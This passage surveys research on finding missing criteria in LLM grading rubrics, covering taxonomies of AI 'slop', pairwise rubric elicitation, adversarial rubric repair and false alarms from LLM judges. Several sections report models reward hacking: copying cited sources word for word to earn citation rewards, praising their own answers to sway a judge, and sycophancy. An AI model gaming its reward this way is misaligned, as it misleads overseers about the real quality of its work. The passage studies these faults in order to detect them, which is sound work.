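In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) identified faults closer to those in answer B. "Slop" is a popular word for low-quality text that appears to come from AI. They asked 19 specialists in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy to define it and list its characteristics. They coded the replies until no new codes appeared, then merged the codes into seven kinds of fault: low density of information, irrelevance, factual errors, bias, repetitive or templated structure, incoherence, and problems of tone. The tone category covers unnatural phrasing, wordiness and needlessly complex vocabulary, as well as tone in the ordinary sense, which only three specialists had mentioned.

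Five professional copy-editors then tried out the codes on the same ten news articles and ten short answers to search queries. When they met to compare results, most of their disagreements were about procedure and terms. For instance, they had not agreed whether to mark every fault or only the worst, or whether "fluency" meant natural language or correct grammar. After the discussion, three of them labelled a larger set, including 45 articles and 10 answers that all three labelled.

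These three editors mostly agreed on where the problems were. Depending on the pair, 64 to 80% of one editor's highlighted passages overlapped with the other's. They agreed much less on how to classify them. Kappa for the seven kinds of problem ranged from 0.01 for tone to 0.18 for factual errors, and kappa for whether a text was slop overall was between −0.12 and 0.11.

| Taxonomy | Material | Kinds of fault | Kappa |
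|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | 150 agent traces | 14 | 0.88 |
| RIFT | 85 rubrics | 8 | 0.64 on average |
| Slop | 19 specialists' definitions | 7 | 0.01 to 0.18, depending on the kind |

The three projects had different readers and material, so their figures are not strictly comparable. Kappa can also be very low when readers use a label for almost everything or almost nothing, even if they mostly agree. Shaib and colleagues therefore put more trust in another measure, Gwet's AC1, which was 0.75 for factual errors and 0.24 for tone. But AC1 can be too high. It would be 0.86 for the two readers who never agreed on an instance of sales talk. Agreement on tone was low by both measures, so the disagreement is probably real.

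The overlap between the highlighted passages suggests that several readers of answer B would pick out many of the same lines. The low agreement on labels is a reason to avoid "tone" as the name of a fault. People may apply "presumed feelings" more consistently because it describes something they can look for in a sentence, but the developer would have to measure that.

Shaib and colleagues report that even capable reasoning LLMs could not reliably identify slop or the passages responsible for it. Standard automatic measures of text also did not match the editors' judgements of relevance, coherence and fluency.

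### When to stop reading

Qi and colleagues stopped when their experts agreed that further rubrics revealed no new kinds of fault and required no substantial changes to the taxonomy, a point researchers call saturation. This is a reasonable stopping rule, but meeting it proves little if the last batch is small, and RIFT's last round had only ten rubrics. If some other fault affected one rubric in twenty, the chance that none of the ten had it would be $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%.

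Saturation also depends on how people divide up the faults. Another version of RIFT, based on the same 85 rubrics, has nine kinds of fault instead of eight. It splits one category into two, one for rubrics that test the wrong thing and one for rubrics that are too rigid. It also adds a category for weights that do not reflect what matters in the request, and drops one for rubrics that give similar scores to good and bad answers.

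The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough idea of how much is left to find. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If readers have noted $N$ failures and $n_1$ kinds of failure appear exactly once among them, then

$$P(\text{the next failure is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N}$$

Suppose readers have noted 200 failures in answers to bereaved users, and 14 kinds of failure appear exactly once. Then an estimated 14/200, or about 7%, of further failures will be of a kind that the taxonomy does not include.

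This works because the next failure the readers find is much like a note removed at random from the 200. The other 199 notes will include one of the same kind unless the removed note was the only one of its kind, which is true of 14 of the 200. The next failure therefore has roughly a 14 in 200 chance of being of a new kind.

About seven of the next 100 failures should be of new kinds, which can help the developer decide whether to keep reading. This estimate is approximate, since another 200 notes could easily have had 10 or 18 kinds that appeared once, making it 5% or 9%. It also depends on how the developer groups the notes. Merging most of the rare kinds into a category called "other tone problems" would lower the estimate even if the developer had read nothing new.

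The estimate treats all failures alike, and the 7% could include the most hurtful ones. It also assumes that future failures come from the same source as past ones. Ten notes on one very odd answer would distort the estimate, because they are not ten independent observations. A new model or prompt can also produce faults that the old system never had, as OpenAI found with the goblins. For a similar reason, Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely. Their participants' criteria depended on the outputs they saw, so a developer can finish the criteria only for one version of a system.

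The most important assumption is that readers can notice the fault. The calculation uses only what they wrote down, so a fault that none of them noticed adds nothing to $n_1$, however common it is. Two hundred more notes from the same people would not help. For example, if the developer's staff are all young and have never had to deal with a death in the family, they may find "She'd be so proud of you" sweet and not note it as a fault.

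Different readers can find faults that the first group missed. Suppose a bereavement counsellor reads the same answers and writes 40 notes, 10 of which fit no existing kind. A quarter of the counsellor's notes are new, compared with the 7% estimated from the first group. But even the counsellor, reading one answer at a time, would not notice that thousands of customers had received the same sentence of sympathy. To find that fault, readers need to compare many answers side by side or use a program to count repeated phrases.

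## Can software find the missing criteria?

A model in training writes far more answers than people can read, and its faults change as it learns. Several research groups therefore use software to propose new criteria. In most of their methods, an LLM writes the criteria, but the evidence it works from varies. It may compare two answers, look through a batch of answers from training, study an agent's failed tasks, or try to write a bad answer that gets full marks. Other methods start from the choices people make between answers.

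### Comparing two answers

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, add criteria to a rubric while a model is training on it. At each step, the model and a comparison model answer the same request. The comparison model is either the version from before training or the version from the previous step. An LLM, o3-mini, receives one answer from each model and the current rubric. It lists the differences between the answers that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. It does this for eight pairs of answers and merges the duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria. The software then scores the model's answers on both the old and new criteria.

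In their example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the only criterion, worth 9 points, is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. Two answers mention this, so both score 9/9. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the other adds that the white solid dissolves slightly in acid, which is true but doesn't help this user. Comparing the answers could therefore produce one criterion that rewards the first addition and another that discourages unneeded detail.

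The remark that the example treats as useful is wrong, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. The new criterion would therefore reward a false statement. An LLM that compares two answers can detect a difference between them, but it must also judge correctly which answer is better.

If o3-mini compared answers B and C, which were written for the bereaved user, nearly every difference it found would be in tone. But it could find those differences only if it had an answer like C to compare with B. It is instructed to base every new criterion on one of the two answers and not on its own knowledge, so it will probably miss any fault that both answers share. The original model therefore seems the better comparison for habits that develop slowly, because the version from one step earlier will have nearly the same habits as the current one.

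Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several sets of criteria. They measured how often LLM judges preferred its answers to fixed reference answers on the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard benchmarks.

| Criteria used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Human-written | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
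| Human-written, plus general criteria for every request | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
| Human-written, plus criteria drawn from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| Human-written, plus comparisons with the original model | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| Human-written, plus comparisons with the previous version | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

Comparing pairs of answers worked better here than studying one answer at a time. Training on human-written criteria raised the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate by 16 points but did not change the length-adjusted rate, so the judges may have been rewarding length. The new criteria added about 8 points to the ordinary rate but only 2 to 4 to the adjusted one.

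The paper also relates the harm from missing criteria to their weight. Let $g^*$ be the push that a complete rubric would give the model in one training step, and $g$ the push from the current rubric. Then

$$\lVert g^* - g \rVert \le s \sum_{k \text{ missing}} |w_k|$$

where $w_k$ is the weight that missing criterion $k$ deserves, and $s$ depends on how sensitive the model's answers are to small changes in its parameters. If condescension deserves 2 points and slogans deserve 1, adding a criterion for condescension cuts the sum from 3 to 1. This is only an upper limit on the error, and it falls only if the new criterion is one that people really hold. The false claim about limewater would not lower it.

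The ten most common themes among the new criteria included practicality, organisation, causal reasoning and the handling of uncertainty. Tone was not among them, partly because many of the requests were scientific problems. In one chemistry example, a new criterion forbade switching languages midway through the answer, a fault that the original rubric did not cover. But o3-mini's instructions included looking out for language switching, so a person had already thought of it.

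### Why the best answers are the most informative

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that software should compare strong answers with each other. Their reason comes from how training uses a score. In the standard formulation, the trained model's probability of giving an answer $y$ is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the original model's probability of giving answer $y$, $r(y)$ is the answer's score, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its original behaviour. Suppose $r$ is the answer's rank under the rubric, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and $\beta$ is 0.2. About 40% of the trained model's answers will then be of the kind that made up the original model's top tenth, and fewer than 8% will be of the kind that made up its bottom half. Misranking two excellent answers therefore affects much more of what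 the trained model writes than misranking two poor ones, which it will rarely produce.

Zhang and colleagues calculated how different scoring errors affect the quality of a model's answers. When the score reversed the order of the best answers, quality collapsed as training moved the model further from its starting point. When the score ranked only the top 10% of answers correctly, quality soon came close to the best achievable.

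In their method, GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the request alone. The software uses this rubric to score a pool of answers from strong models and picks the two highest-scoring answers. GPT-4.1 then revises the rubric to separate those two, and the software scores the pool again.

One prompt is to give the likely diagnosis for a girl with pain near the inner corner of her eye, chills and double vision. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro identify a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and both score 18/20. GPT-4.1 identifies a difference between them: only one says the girl needs an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis. It adds a 2-point criterion for the scan and a 1-point criterion for noting that the clot can affect other nerves, and makes some other changes. The answers then score 25/27 and 22/27.

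Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on medical requests with rubrics made in different ways. GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, the finished version of that base model. The researchers also tested the trained model on HealthBench.

| How the rubric was made | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| From the request alone | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| One comparison of weaker answers | 22.4% | 29.1% |
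| One comparison of strong answers | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Four comparisons of strong answers | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| Four comparisons of strong answers from varied models | 34.4% | 35.1% |

The researchers used GPT-4.1 both to propose the criteria and to judge the comparisons, so that disagreement between two models would not obscure the effect of the answers. As a result, the win rate partly measures how well the rubric captured GPT-4.1's own preferences. The HealthBench scores are better evidence of a real improvement because physicians wrote that benchmark's criteria.

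The refined rubrics still often failed to distinguish between strong answers. On pairs of such answers, the original rubrics matched GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time, and the best refined rubrics matched it 49.2% of the time, with ties counted as errors.

This way of choosing pairs suits the bank-account request. Answers B and C both score 12/12, so the software would pick them for comparison even if no one suspected a fault. But GPT-4.1 would then have to decide that tone deserves a criterion, which it seldom did in the medical study. An LLM that the researchers used to sort the rubric changes classed only 0.5% as concerning communication quality or tone, and more of those came from the weaker answers than from the strong ones. The researchers also excluded creative and open-ended requests from one of their general collections, because they wanted requests for which one answer is objectively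 better.

### Habits that appear during training

Comparing two answers can reveal a difference, and comparing a larger batch can also show how common a habit is. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) used batches to train an eight-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes long research reports. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes a starting rubric for each question from the results of a web search. At every training step, GPT-4.1 then reads all the model's answers to the question, along with the material the model found, and writes new criteria. Positive criteria reward useful content missing from the rubric, and negative criteria penalise bad habits, including reward hacking.

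One such habit was copying cited sources word for word. The model also earned rewards for citing passages that supported its claims, and copying a passage is the surest way to make a claim match it. GPT-4.1 could see the copied text in the batch and write a criterion against it, without anyone having to anticipate the problem.

To keep the rubric from growing indefinitely, the software drops any added criterion on which all the answers get the same score. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps the top ones. For a yes-or-no criterion met by a share $p$ of the answers, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. For example, if the criterion is whether an answer presumes the user's feelings, the standard deviation across eight answers is 0.5 if four of them do, 0.33 if one does, and 0 if all eight do.

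Dropping a criterion that every answer fails does not affect training at that step, because training compares answers with each other and they all lose the same points. But it removes the record of the fault, so a developer who took the remaining criteria as a list of the model's weaknesses would miss the faults that appear in every answer. Very rare faults can go unrecorded in the same way, because most batches will not contain one.

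The finished model averaged 65.6 on four benchmarks of long answers, compared with 53.9 before this stage of training and 64.9 for OpenAI's much more expensive Deep Research. This stage also included separate rewards for format, searching and citations, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the changing criteria.

People can write criteria against observed exploits themselves, as Huang and colleagues did in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025). Rezaei and colleagues describe one such exploit, in which a model praised its own answer with sentences like "The following advice is the most relevant". This often persuaded the judge that the advice was relevant. Answer B does something similar when it offers a "simple, stress-free roadmap" and a "ready-to-send letter". A judge might more readily credit a usable letter when the heading already calls it one, so a model can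 start using this tone because it earns points for content.

A system that revises its own rubric also risks losing criteria that were working. *AMARIS* (2026) keeps a fixed core of criteria and has an LLM revise only the others. The LLM's instructions are to keep notes on what it has learned and to avoid drastic changes while the model is learning well. The sample note in the instructions is about a criterion for wit that a model can satisfy with sarcasm. A model could similarly satisfy a criterion for warmth by gushing.

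### Choices that the rubric does not predict

When people choose between answers, they can react to things that no LLM has noticed. A developer can find those reactions by predicting people's choices from the existing criteria and studying the cases where the prediction fails. The model for paired comparisons can make the predictions if a weighted sum of the verdicts takes the place of each answer's quality:

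$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_k b_k (m_k^i - m_k^j)}}$$

Here $m_k^i$ is the verdict on criterion $k$ for answer $i$, and $b_k$ is how much that criterion seems to matter to people. Answers B and C have the same verdicts, so the model predicts that people will split evenly between them. If eight out of ten people choose C, something other than the six criteria is influencing them.

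One pair could be an accident, so the developer collects many such pairs and looks for what the preferred answers have in common. An LLM might suggest that the rejected answers tend to tell users what they are feeling. The developer has a judge score every pair on that quality, adds the scores to the model, and checks whether the model then predicts choices better on pairs not used in the search.

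VibeCheck and Inverse Constitutional AI use LLMs to put people's preferences into words. In VibeCheck, an LLM proposes qualities on which two models' answers differ, such as formality or friendliness, and the software tests how well these qualities predict which answer people prefer. In Inverse Constitutional AI, an LLM suggests principles that could explain a set of choices, and the software keeps the principles that best reproduce those choices.

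*What's In My Human Feedback?* uses a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that learns to represent each text as a combination of a few patterns from a large set. The software finds the patterns that correlate with people's choices, and an LLM then describes them. This method can therefore find patterns that no LLM would have suggested, although the LLM may still describe them badly.

These methods are well suited to finding faults of tone if the people making the choices dislike those faults. Users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The software might have identified praise for the user as a missing criterion based on their choices. A preference that the rubric doesn't explain can reflect a missing criterion or a bias, and the developer has to decide which.

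### Failures across versions of an agent

In *When the Critic Falls Behind*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) look for criteria in the failures of an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps. They leave the model unchanged and improve its harness, the software that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. Each improvement removes some failures and can expose others, so a fixed list of weaknesses goes out of date.

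In each round, the agent attempts a set of tasks. An LLM writes a report on every failed attempt, looks for patterns that recur across tasks, and turns them into criteria. For every attempt, successful or not, it then marks each criterion as satisfied, violated, or not applicable. Its input at this step leaves out whether the attempt succeeded, so it can't simply mark every failure as a violation.

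The software tests each new criterion before adding it, and rejects it if it rarely applies, if failed attempts don't violate it, or if successful attempts violate it just as often. Suppose a bank's agent tries to close accounts for bereaved customers 50 times and succeeds 30 times. An LLM reads the 20 failures and proposes two criteria.

| Proposed criterion | Violations in 20 failures | Violations in 30 successes | Result |
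|---|---|---|---|
| Checks that the name on the death certificate matches the account | 12 (60%) | 3 (10%) | Admitted |
| Does not tell the customer how they feel | 10 (50%) | 15 (50%) | Rejected |

The software rejects the criterion about feelings because success is measured only by whether the account is closed, and an agent can close the account while upsetting the customer. If success also required a satisfied customer, the same criterion might pass.

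The software puts each admitted criterion on probation and makes it active once it has proved useful. When the failures a criterion describes stop occurring, it becomes dormant, and the software can revive it if they return. The software retires only criteria that stay uninformative. Dormancy would suit a criterion such as OpenAI's ban on goblins, which might seem unnecessary for one model but be needed again for the next.

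The software then ranks the active criteria by their usefulness for the current version:

$$U = D + 0.5\,C + P + 0.5\,N - 0.5\,R$$

Here $D$ is how well the criterion separates successes from failures, $C$ is the share of current failures it covers, $P$ is how well a violation predicts failure, $N$ is the new failures it identifies, and $R$ is its overlap with other criteria. The ranking uses a cautious estimate of $U$, its 20th percentile, so that a few lucky observations do not put a criterion first. The top ten criteria guide the next changes to the harness.

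The software tests each proposed harness on separate tasks and accepts it only if it completes more of them by a set margin. The criteria are never used as the agent's score, so a poor one can waste effort but can't make a worse harness look better.

On tasks not used in the process, the agent succeeded 53.7% of the time with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, compared with 49.2% for the best competing method and 44.2% for the original harness. With GLM-4.7-Flash, the figures were 38.0%, 32.7% and 24.5%. The competing methods also differ in how they edit the harness, so these gaps don't measure the value of the changing criteria alone.

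### Answers written to defeat the rubric

The methods so far depend on a fault appearing in someone's answers. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM to produce faults deliberately before any training. This LLM, the attacker, tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. A second LLM checks that the answer gets full marks, and a third, the quality judge, checks that the defect is real and makes the answer substantially worse. If the answer passes both checks, another LLM repairs the rubric. The repair is accepted only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria have been preserved.

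In a simple case, the user asks for the capital of France and the rubric checks only that the answer names Paris. The attacker writes that the capital is Paris and that Paris is in Asia. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

The attacker is looking for answers like Answer B, which scores 6/6 because this method weights every criterion equally. If the quality judge agrees that B's tone is a serious defect, the repair might add the criterion "does not tell the user how they feel", which would lower B's score to 6/7. In the next round, the attacker could leave out the line about the user's feelings and open with a slogan about grief and paperwork. The process ends after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted repair.

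Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which the better answer was known. Rubrics written directly from the request picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, Zhang and colleagues' method 74.0%, and the repaired rubrics 77.1%. The repair worked best when an LLM wrote full answers designed to defeat the rubric. Accuracy was 71.7% when the LLM looked for weaknesses without writing a full answer, and 72.8% when it wrote answers without trying to defeat the rubric.

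Compared with rubrics written directly, accuracy rose by 13 points on one set of mathematical problems but by 4 on a set of ordinary chat, where tone is more likely to matter. A quality judge can also confirm an error in a proof more easily than condescension in a sentence. The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the attacker, the quality judge and the repairer. If that model rates "your father would be so proud of you!" as touching, the attacker is unlikely to report it as a defect, and the judge is unlikely to accept it as one.

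### What generated rubrics leave out

Most of these methods start from an LLM-written rubric, so the quality of that first draft matters. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared such drafts with rubrics written by people. Expert annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers. LLM judges then chose the better answer in each of 1,147 pairs, using either their own criteria or the human ones.

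The judges were about 27 percentage points more accurate with the human criteria than with their own. Giving them more computation didn't close the gap. It kept helping with the human criteria, but soon stopped helping when the judges wrote their own.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to requirements that a request implies but doesn't state. In one of their examples, someone who asks for an explanation of blockchain for their grandparents needs an answer without jargon, although the request doesn't say so. The bereaved user's request also has an unstated requirement of this kind.

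However, the pairs were chosen to be difficult. In many, the worse answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident, so the difference is probably smaller on everyday requests. The human rubrics are also incomplete, because the annotators wrote them without reading any answers, and people often add criteria after reading some.

The instructions for writing a rubric may also play down tone. When Gunjal and colleagues had LLMs generate rubrics, their prompt defined four levels of importance. It listed critical facts and safety checks as "Essential", and style and extra depth as "Optional". An LLM that follows this prompt will give tone little weight even if it includes a criterion for it.

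Models can write general criteria for tone. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had five models from GPT-4o's generation write criteria for four established datasets. When the models were shown some examples, every criterion that three of them wrote for HelpSteer2, where quality includes tone and empathy, matched one that people had used. For summaries of biomedical papers, no more than 75% matched, even with examples.

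The match rate measures whether the generated criteria are sensible, not whether any are missing. If people use five criteria and a model writes four, three of which match different human ones, the match rate is 75%, but the model has recovered only 60% of the human list. A model that wrote only "the answer is clear" could score 100%. General criteria can also reward the wrong answer, as "the answer is empathetic" would match a human criterion perfectly and still give a point to answer B.

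Siro and colleagues also found that models applied their own criteria fairly consistently, while different models agreed much less. A developer who has one model write a criterion and another apply it should therefore test the combination. Newer models may differ less. *RUBAS* (2026), a paper on agent safety, found that rubrics from GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5 produced broadly similar patterns of scores on 200 examples. But models that agree can all be too lenient. A version that people had revised was generally stricter, mainly because they had tightened vague or lenient criteria.

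### Too many candidates

An LLM can write hundreds of criteria to try to avoid omissions, but someone then has to choose among them. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) measures how hard that choice is. It uses tasks in which a lawyer or adviser checks a company's documents before a deal. Senior practitioners had written 58 to 73 criteria for each task, and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reconstruct them from the instructions and documents.

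One call to the model recovered 78% of the experts' criteria, averaged over three types of task. The researchers then had the model search the documents in several ways, taking each contract provision in turn, following each company or person across documents, and checking whether each stated fact appeared where it should. In an illustrative case, the main text mentions seven staff bonuses worth $1.85 million, but a table lists six worth $1.775 million. The mismatch suggests a criterion requiring the reviewer to notice it. These searches produced 336 to 478 candidate criteria per task and recovered 87.6% of the experts' criteria.

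Each new angle added 6 to 10 percentage points, while more attempts from the same angles added at most 1.5. To try new angles on tone, a developer might have an LLM list what each sentence assumes about the reader, then describe how it would sound in a letter from a bank. That would probably help more than asking for another fifty criteria.

400 criteria were too many to use, so the researchers ranked them without looking at the experts' list. Their software favoured criteria that closely resembled five others, on the assumption that an important requirement would come up repeatedly. They compared this with a selection made using the experts' list, which developers wouldn't have in practice.

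| Criteria kept | Share of experts' criteria recovered by the ranking | Share recovered with the experts' list in hand |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| 100 | 53.1% | 87.6% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% |

Sixty well-chosen criteria would have recovered everything in the pool, but the ranking recovered well under half. Repetition is a poor guide to importance, partly because near-copies of one criterion all rank high. In the bank-account example, ten versions of "mentions the death certificate" would push out a single criterion about presumed feelings. Two attempts to have an LLM prune the list did worse because the LLM removed useful but unusual criteria.

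This simple ranking causes part of the gap, and choosing each new criterion for what it adds to those already chosen might work much better. The final test covered only four tasks, an LLM from the same family as the generator decided which criteria matched, and the experts' list is a matter of judgement. Even so, the ranking did badly on all four tasks, and a developer who reports only what a large pool contains will overstate what the finished rubric covers.

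### Who decides that something is a fault

Each method needs a sign that the rubric is incomplete, and then someone or something has to decide that the omission matters.

| Starting point | Sign that a criterion is missing | What decides that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers | A difference the rubric ignores | An LLM |
| A batch from training | A habit the rubric ignores | An LLM |
| People's choices | Choices the rubric fails to predict | The people choosing |
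| An agent's failures | Behaviour more common in failed tasks | The test of success |
| An attack on the rubric | Full marks for a bad answer | An LLM |

When an LLM decides, repeating the comparison helps only with problems it sometimes notices. If o3-mini has a 20% chance of noticing a remark that presumes someone's feelings in any one comparison, and the comparisons are independent, it has an 83% chance of noticing at least once in eight. If it considers such remarks kind, more comparisons won't help. *Beyond Correctness* gives some reason for concern, since its LLM judges, all from 2025 or earlier, did little better than guessing when both texts were competent.

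A second model from another developer can catch some of the criteria the first one misses. Karkehabadi and colleagues found that, on two tasks, even the same model missed different requirements depending on the method used. One call recovered 82.9% of the experts' criteria, the search from several angles recovered 89.5%, and the two together recovered 93.4%. But models trained on similar text and preferences may all overrate warm, polished prose, in which case combining them would not correct the bias.

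People's choices avoid this problem but reflect the limits of the people making them. They are also expensive, so it makes sense to collect them where the rubric is least informative. Zhang and colleagues' software already finds pairs of answers that tie near the top. A developer could show those pairs to bereavement counsellors rather than to GPT-4.1, ask which answer they would send, and have an LLM suggest a description of the difference only after they have chosen. The LLM would then be explaining a real human preference between answers B and C.

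Most of these methods also work on one request at a time. They could find a patronising sentence, but not one that is harmless in a single answer and repeated to thousands of customers. To find that repetition, the software has to pool answers to many requests, as OpenAI's staff did when they counted mentions of goblins.

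## What can go wrong when a criterion is added?

A new criterion needs testing before it affects a score, whether a person or an LLM proposed it. The earlier example, "does not tell the user how they feel", is worth 2 points on the bank-account rubric. It puts answers A and C above answer B, which looks right, but three answers are too few to test it well.

Taken literally, the wording also forbids a reply from acknowledging feelings the user has mentioned. The developer should therefore add "unless the user has said so", as in the definition of presumed feelings. The judge then has to see the user's message as well as the reply.

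### False alarms

Even with the better wording, the judge will make some mistakes. When a fault is rare, most of the judge's flags can be wrong, as with the open-ended critic. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers presume the user's feelings, and the judge catches 80 of them. If it also wrongly flags more than 80 of the other 9,900 answers, most of its flags will be wrong.

| | Judge wrongly flags 5% of the other answers | Judge wrongly flags 0.1% |
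|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 80 | 80 |
| False flags | 495 | 10 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 14% | 89% |

The share of flags that are correct is the judge's precision. In general,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of answers with the fault, $s$ is the share of those that the judge flags, and $f$ is the share of the other answers that it flags wrongly. When $\pi$ is small, $f$ matters far more than $s$. Catching every faulty answer would raise the 14% only to 17%.

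False alarms also make progress harder to see. If the developer halves the number of faulty answers, the first judge's flags fall only from 575 to about 538, which could be mistaken for random variation, while the second judge's fall from 90 to 50.

Showing that a false-alarm rate is low takes many labelled answers. If the rate is $f$, the chance that a judge makes no false flags on $n$ sound answers is $(1-f)^n$, which drops to 5% when $n$ is about $3/f$. Finding no false flags on 100 sound answers therefore rules out only rates above about 3%, and a 3% rate would still produce 297 false flags. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 sound answers. It takes less work to run the criterion on real outputs and read 100 of its flags. This gives a direct estimate of precision but doesn't show how many faults the judge missed.

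### MagicSchool's evaluators

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes many false alarms at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. Its evaluators are LLM judges, each with a rubric for one kind of failure. Analysts read the flags and decide whether the product needs changing, while a separate system moderates conversations as they happen. Over six months, 2.5 million evaluations produced 140,000 flags. A second LLM re-examined every flag and did not confirm 94% of them.

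The team changed 21 evaluators, most of which now judge an answer up to three, four or five times and raise a flag only if every run finds the failure. If runs were independent, requiring three to agree would cut a 5% false-alarm rate to about 0.01%, but it would also cut the share of real failures caught from 80% to 51%. When the team tried this on three evaluators without changing anything else, the number of flags fell by only about 40%, which suggests that a judge mostly repeats its mistakes.

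Rohlfs and colleagues also chose a judge model for each evaluator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on many questions of tone and writing, and GPT-5.4 on mathematics and structure. Finally, they rewrote most of the rubrics so that only clear failures counted. Depending on the evaluator, the new wording tells the judge to pass judgement calls, to flag a failure only if it dominates the answer, or not to flag an answer because of a single checklist item. The team's records suggest that this rewriting helped most, but they did not measure each change separately.

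On 2,482 synthetic test cases, total flags fell from 4,002 to 88 while correct flags rose from 24 to 43, which raised precision from 0.6% to 48.9%. The extra correct flags may be partly due to stricter wording that the team added to nine evaluators for high-priority failures.

An evaluator that flags almost nothing has few false alarms, so the team also tested whether the evaluators still caught the worst failures. They created 570 answers with deliberate, obvious failures, between 12 and 79 for each evaluator, and people checked every one. In one case, a pupil discloses thoughts of self-harm in the middle of an essay and the AI comments only on the essay. The final versions caught all 570, whereas one of the old evaluators had missed more than a quarter of its cases. The team also rejected a draft of the student-safety rubric because it passed an answer that ignored a pupil's distress.

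Even with a perfect result on 12 cases, the true catch rate could be as low as 73.5%. The team also left out borderline cases, so the test did not measure whether the evaluators catch milder failures. That matters for tone, which four evaluators covered along with the AI's role as a teaching tool.

| Evaluator | What it looks for | Cases flagged before | Cases flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression | Imitating human feelings | 2.01% | 0% |
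| Sycophancy | Excessive, unearned praise | 0.32% | 0% |
| Educational domain | Non-educational content | 1.25% | 0% |
| On track | Failing to return to the learning task | 1.69% | 0% |

These four flagged none of the 2,482 cases after the changes, so the rise in precision does not show that their flags are now reliable. Thirty of the 43 correct flags were for malformed or cut-off answers.

Under the original sycophancy rubric, three phrases of praise close together were enough for a flag, so the judge flagged warm feedback that also corrected the pupil's work. Under the rewritten rubric, the judge must be able to quote the sycophancy, which must be unmistakable on a careful first reading, dominate the answer, and belong to one of four listed types. One of those types, excessive praise, requires at least five phrases of praise that visibly crowd out the educational content.

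The first two conditions would suit the new criterion for the bank-account rubric, since the judge could quote "You must be feeling completely overwhelmed" and few readers would find it ambiguous. A requirement that the fault dominate the answer would remove the false alarms, but it would also defeat the criterion's purpose. Answer B would pass, because the quoted line is one sentence in an answer made up mostly of correct steps and a usable letter.

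Many of MagicSchool's evaluators receive only the AI's answer, which keeps irrelevant text out of the judge's input and saves money. That would not work here, because the judge also needs what the user said about their feelings.

Precision may be lower on new material, because the team chose its final settings using the same 2,482 cases. The two precision figures are also not strictly comparable, because people checked all 88 later flags, while the team used fixed rules to dismiss some of the earlier 4,002. Five broader evaluators, most of which checked whether an answer followed a set of instructions, still flagged between 2% and 21% of cases and did not go into use. The team now thinks it should build a separate evaluator for each of the most important instructions, which is a reason to prefer a narrow criterion like "does not tell the user how they feel" to a broad one like "follows our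 style guide".

### Does the verdict depend on the answer?

A judge can also give a verdict that has little to do with the answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, judge four models' answers to HealthBench questions. They trained a program to predict the verdicts from the text of the criteria alone. Its balanced accuracy was 80 to 88%, depending on which model's answers were being judged. Always guessing the more common verdict would score 50%.

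Being able to predict a judge's verdicts from a criterion's text does not prove that the judge ignored the answers. A criterion that requires an exact drug dose is harder to meet than one that requires general advice, so its text would help to predict even a perfect judge's verdicts.

Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two more direct tests. In one, they kept the answer and reversed the criterion, which should reverse the verdict. The verdict reversed for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. In most of the other cases, the judge marked both the criterion and its opposite as unmet. Some of those verdicts could be right, since an answer that never mentions antibiotics neither recommends them nor advises against them.

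The other test used the same criterion with two answers, one written to meet it and one to break it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was right on both answers in 37.7% of 493 pairs and wrong on both in 17.8%. Random guessing would give 25% for each. The model is small and old, and a current judge should do much better, but a developer can easily check by testing a criterion and its opposite, such as "tells the user how they feel" and "does not tell the user how they feel". Every answer should meet exactly one of them, so if the judge gives the same verdict on both, one of the verdicts is wrong.

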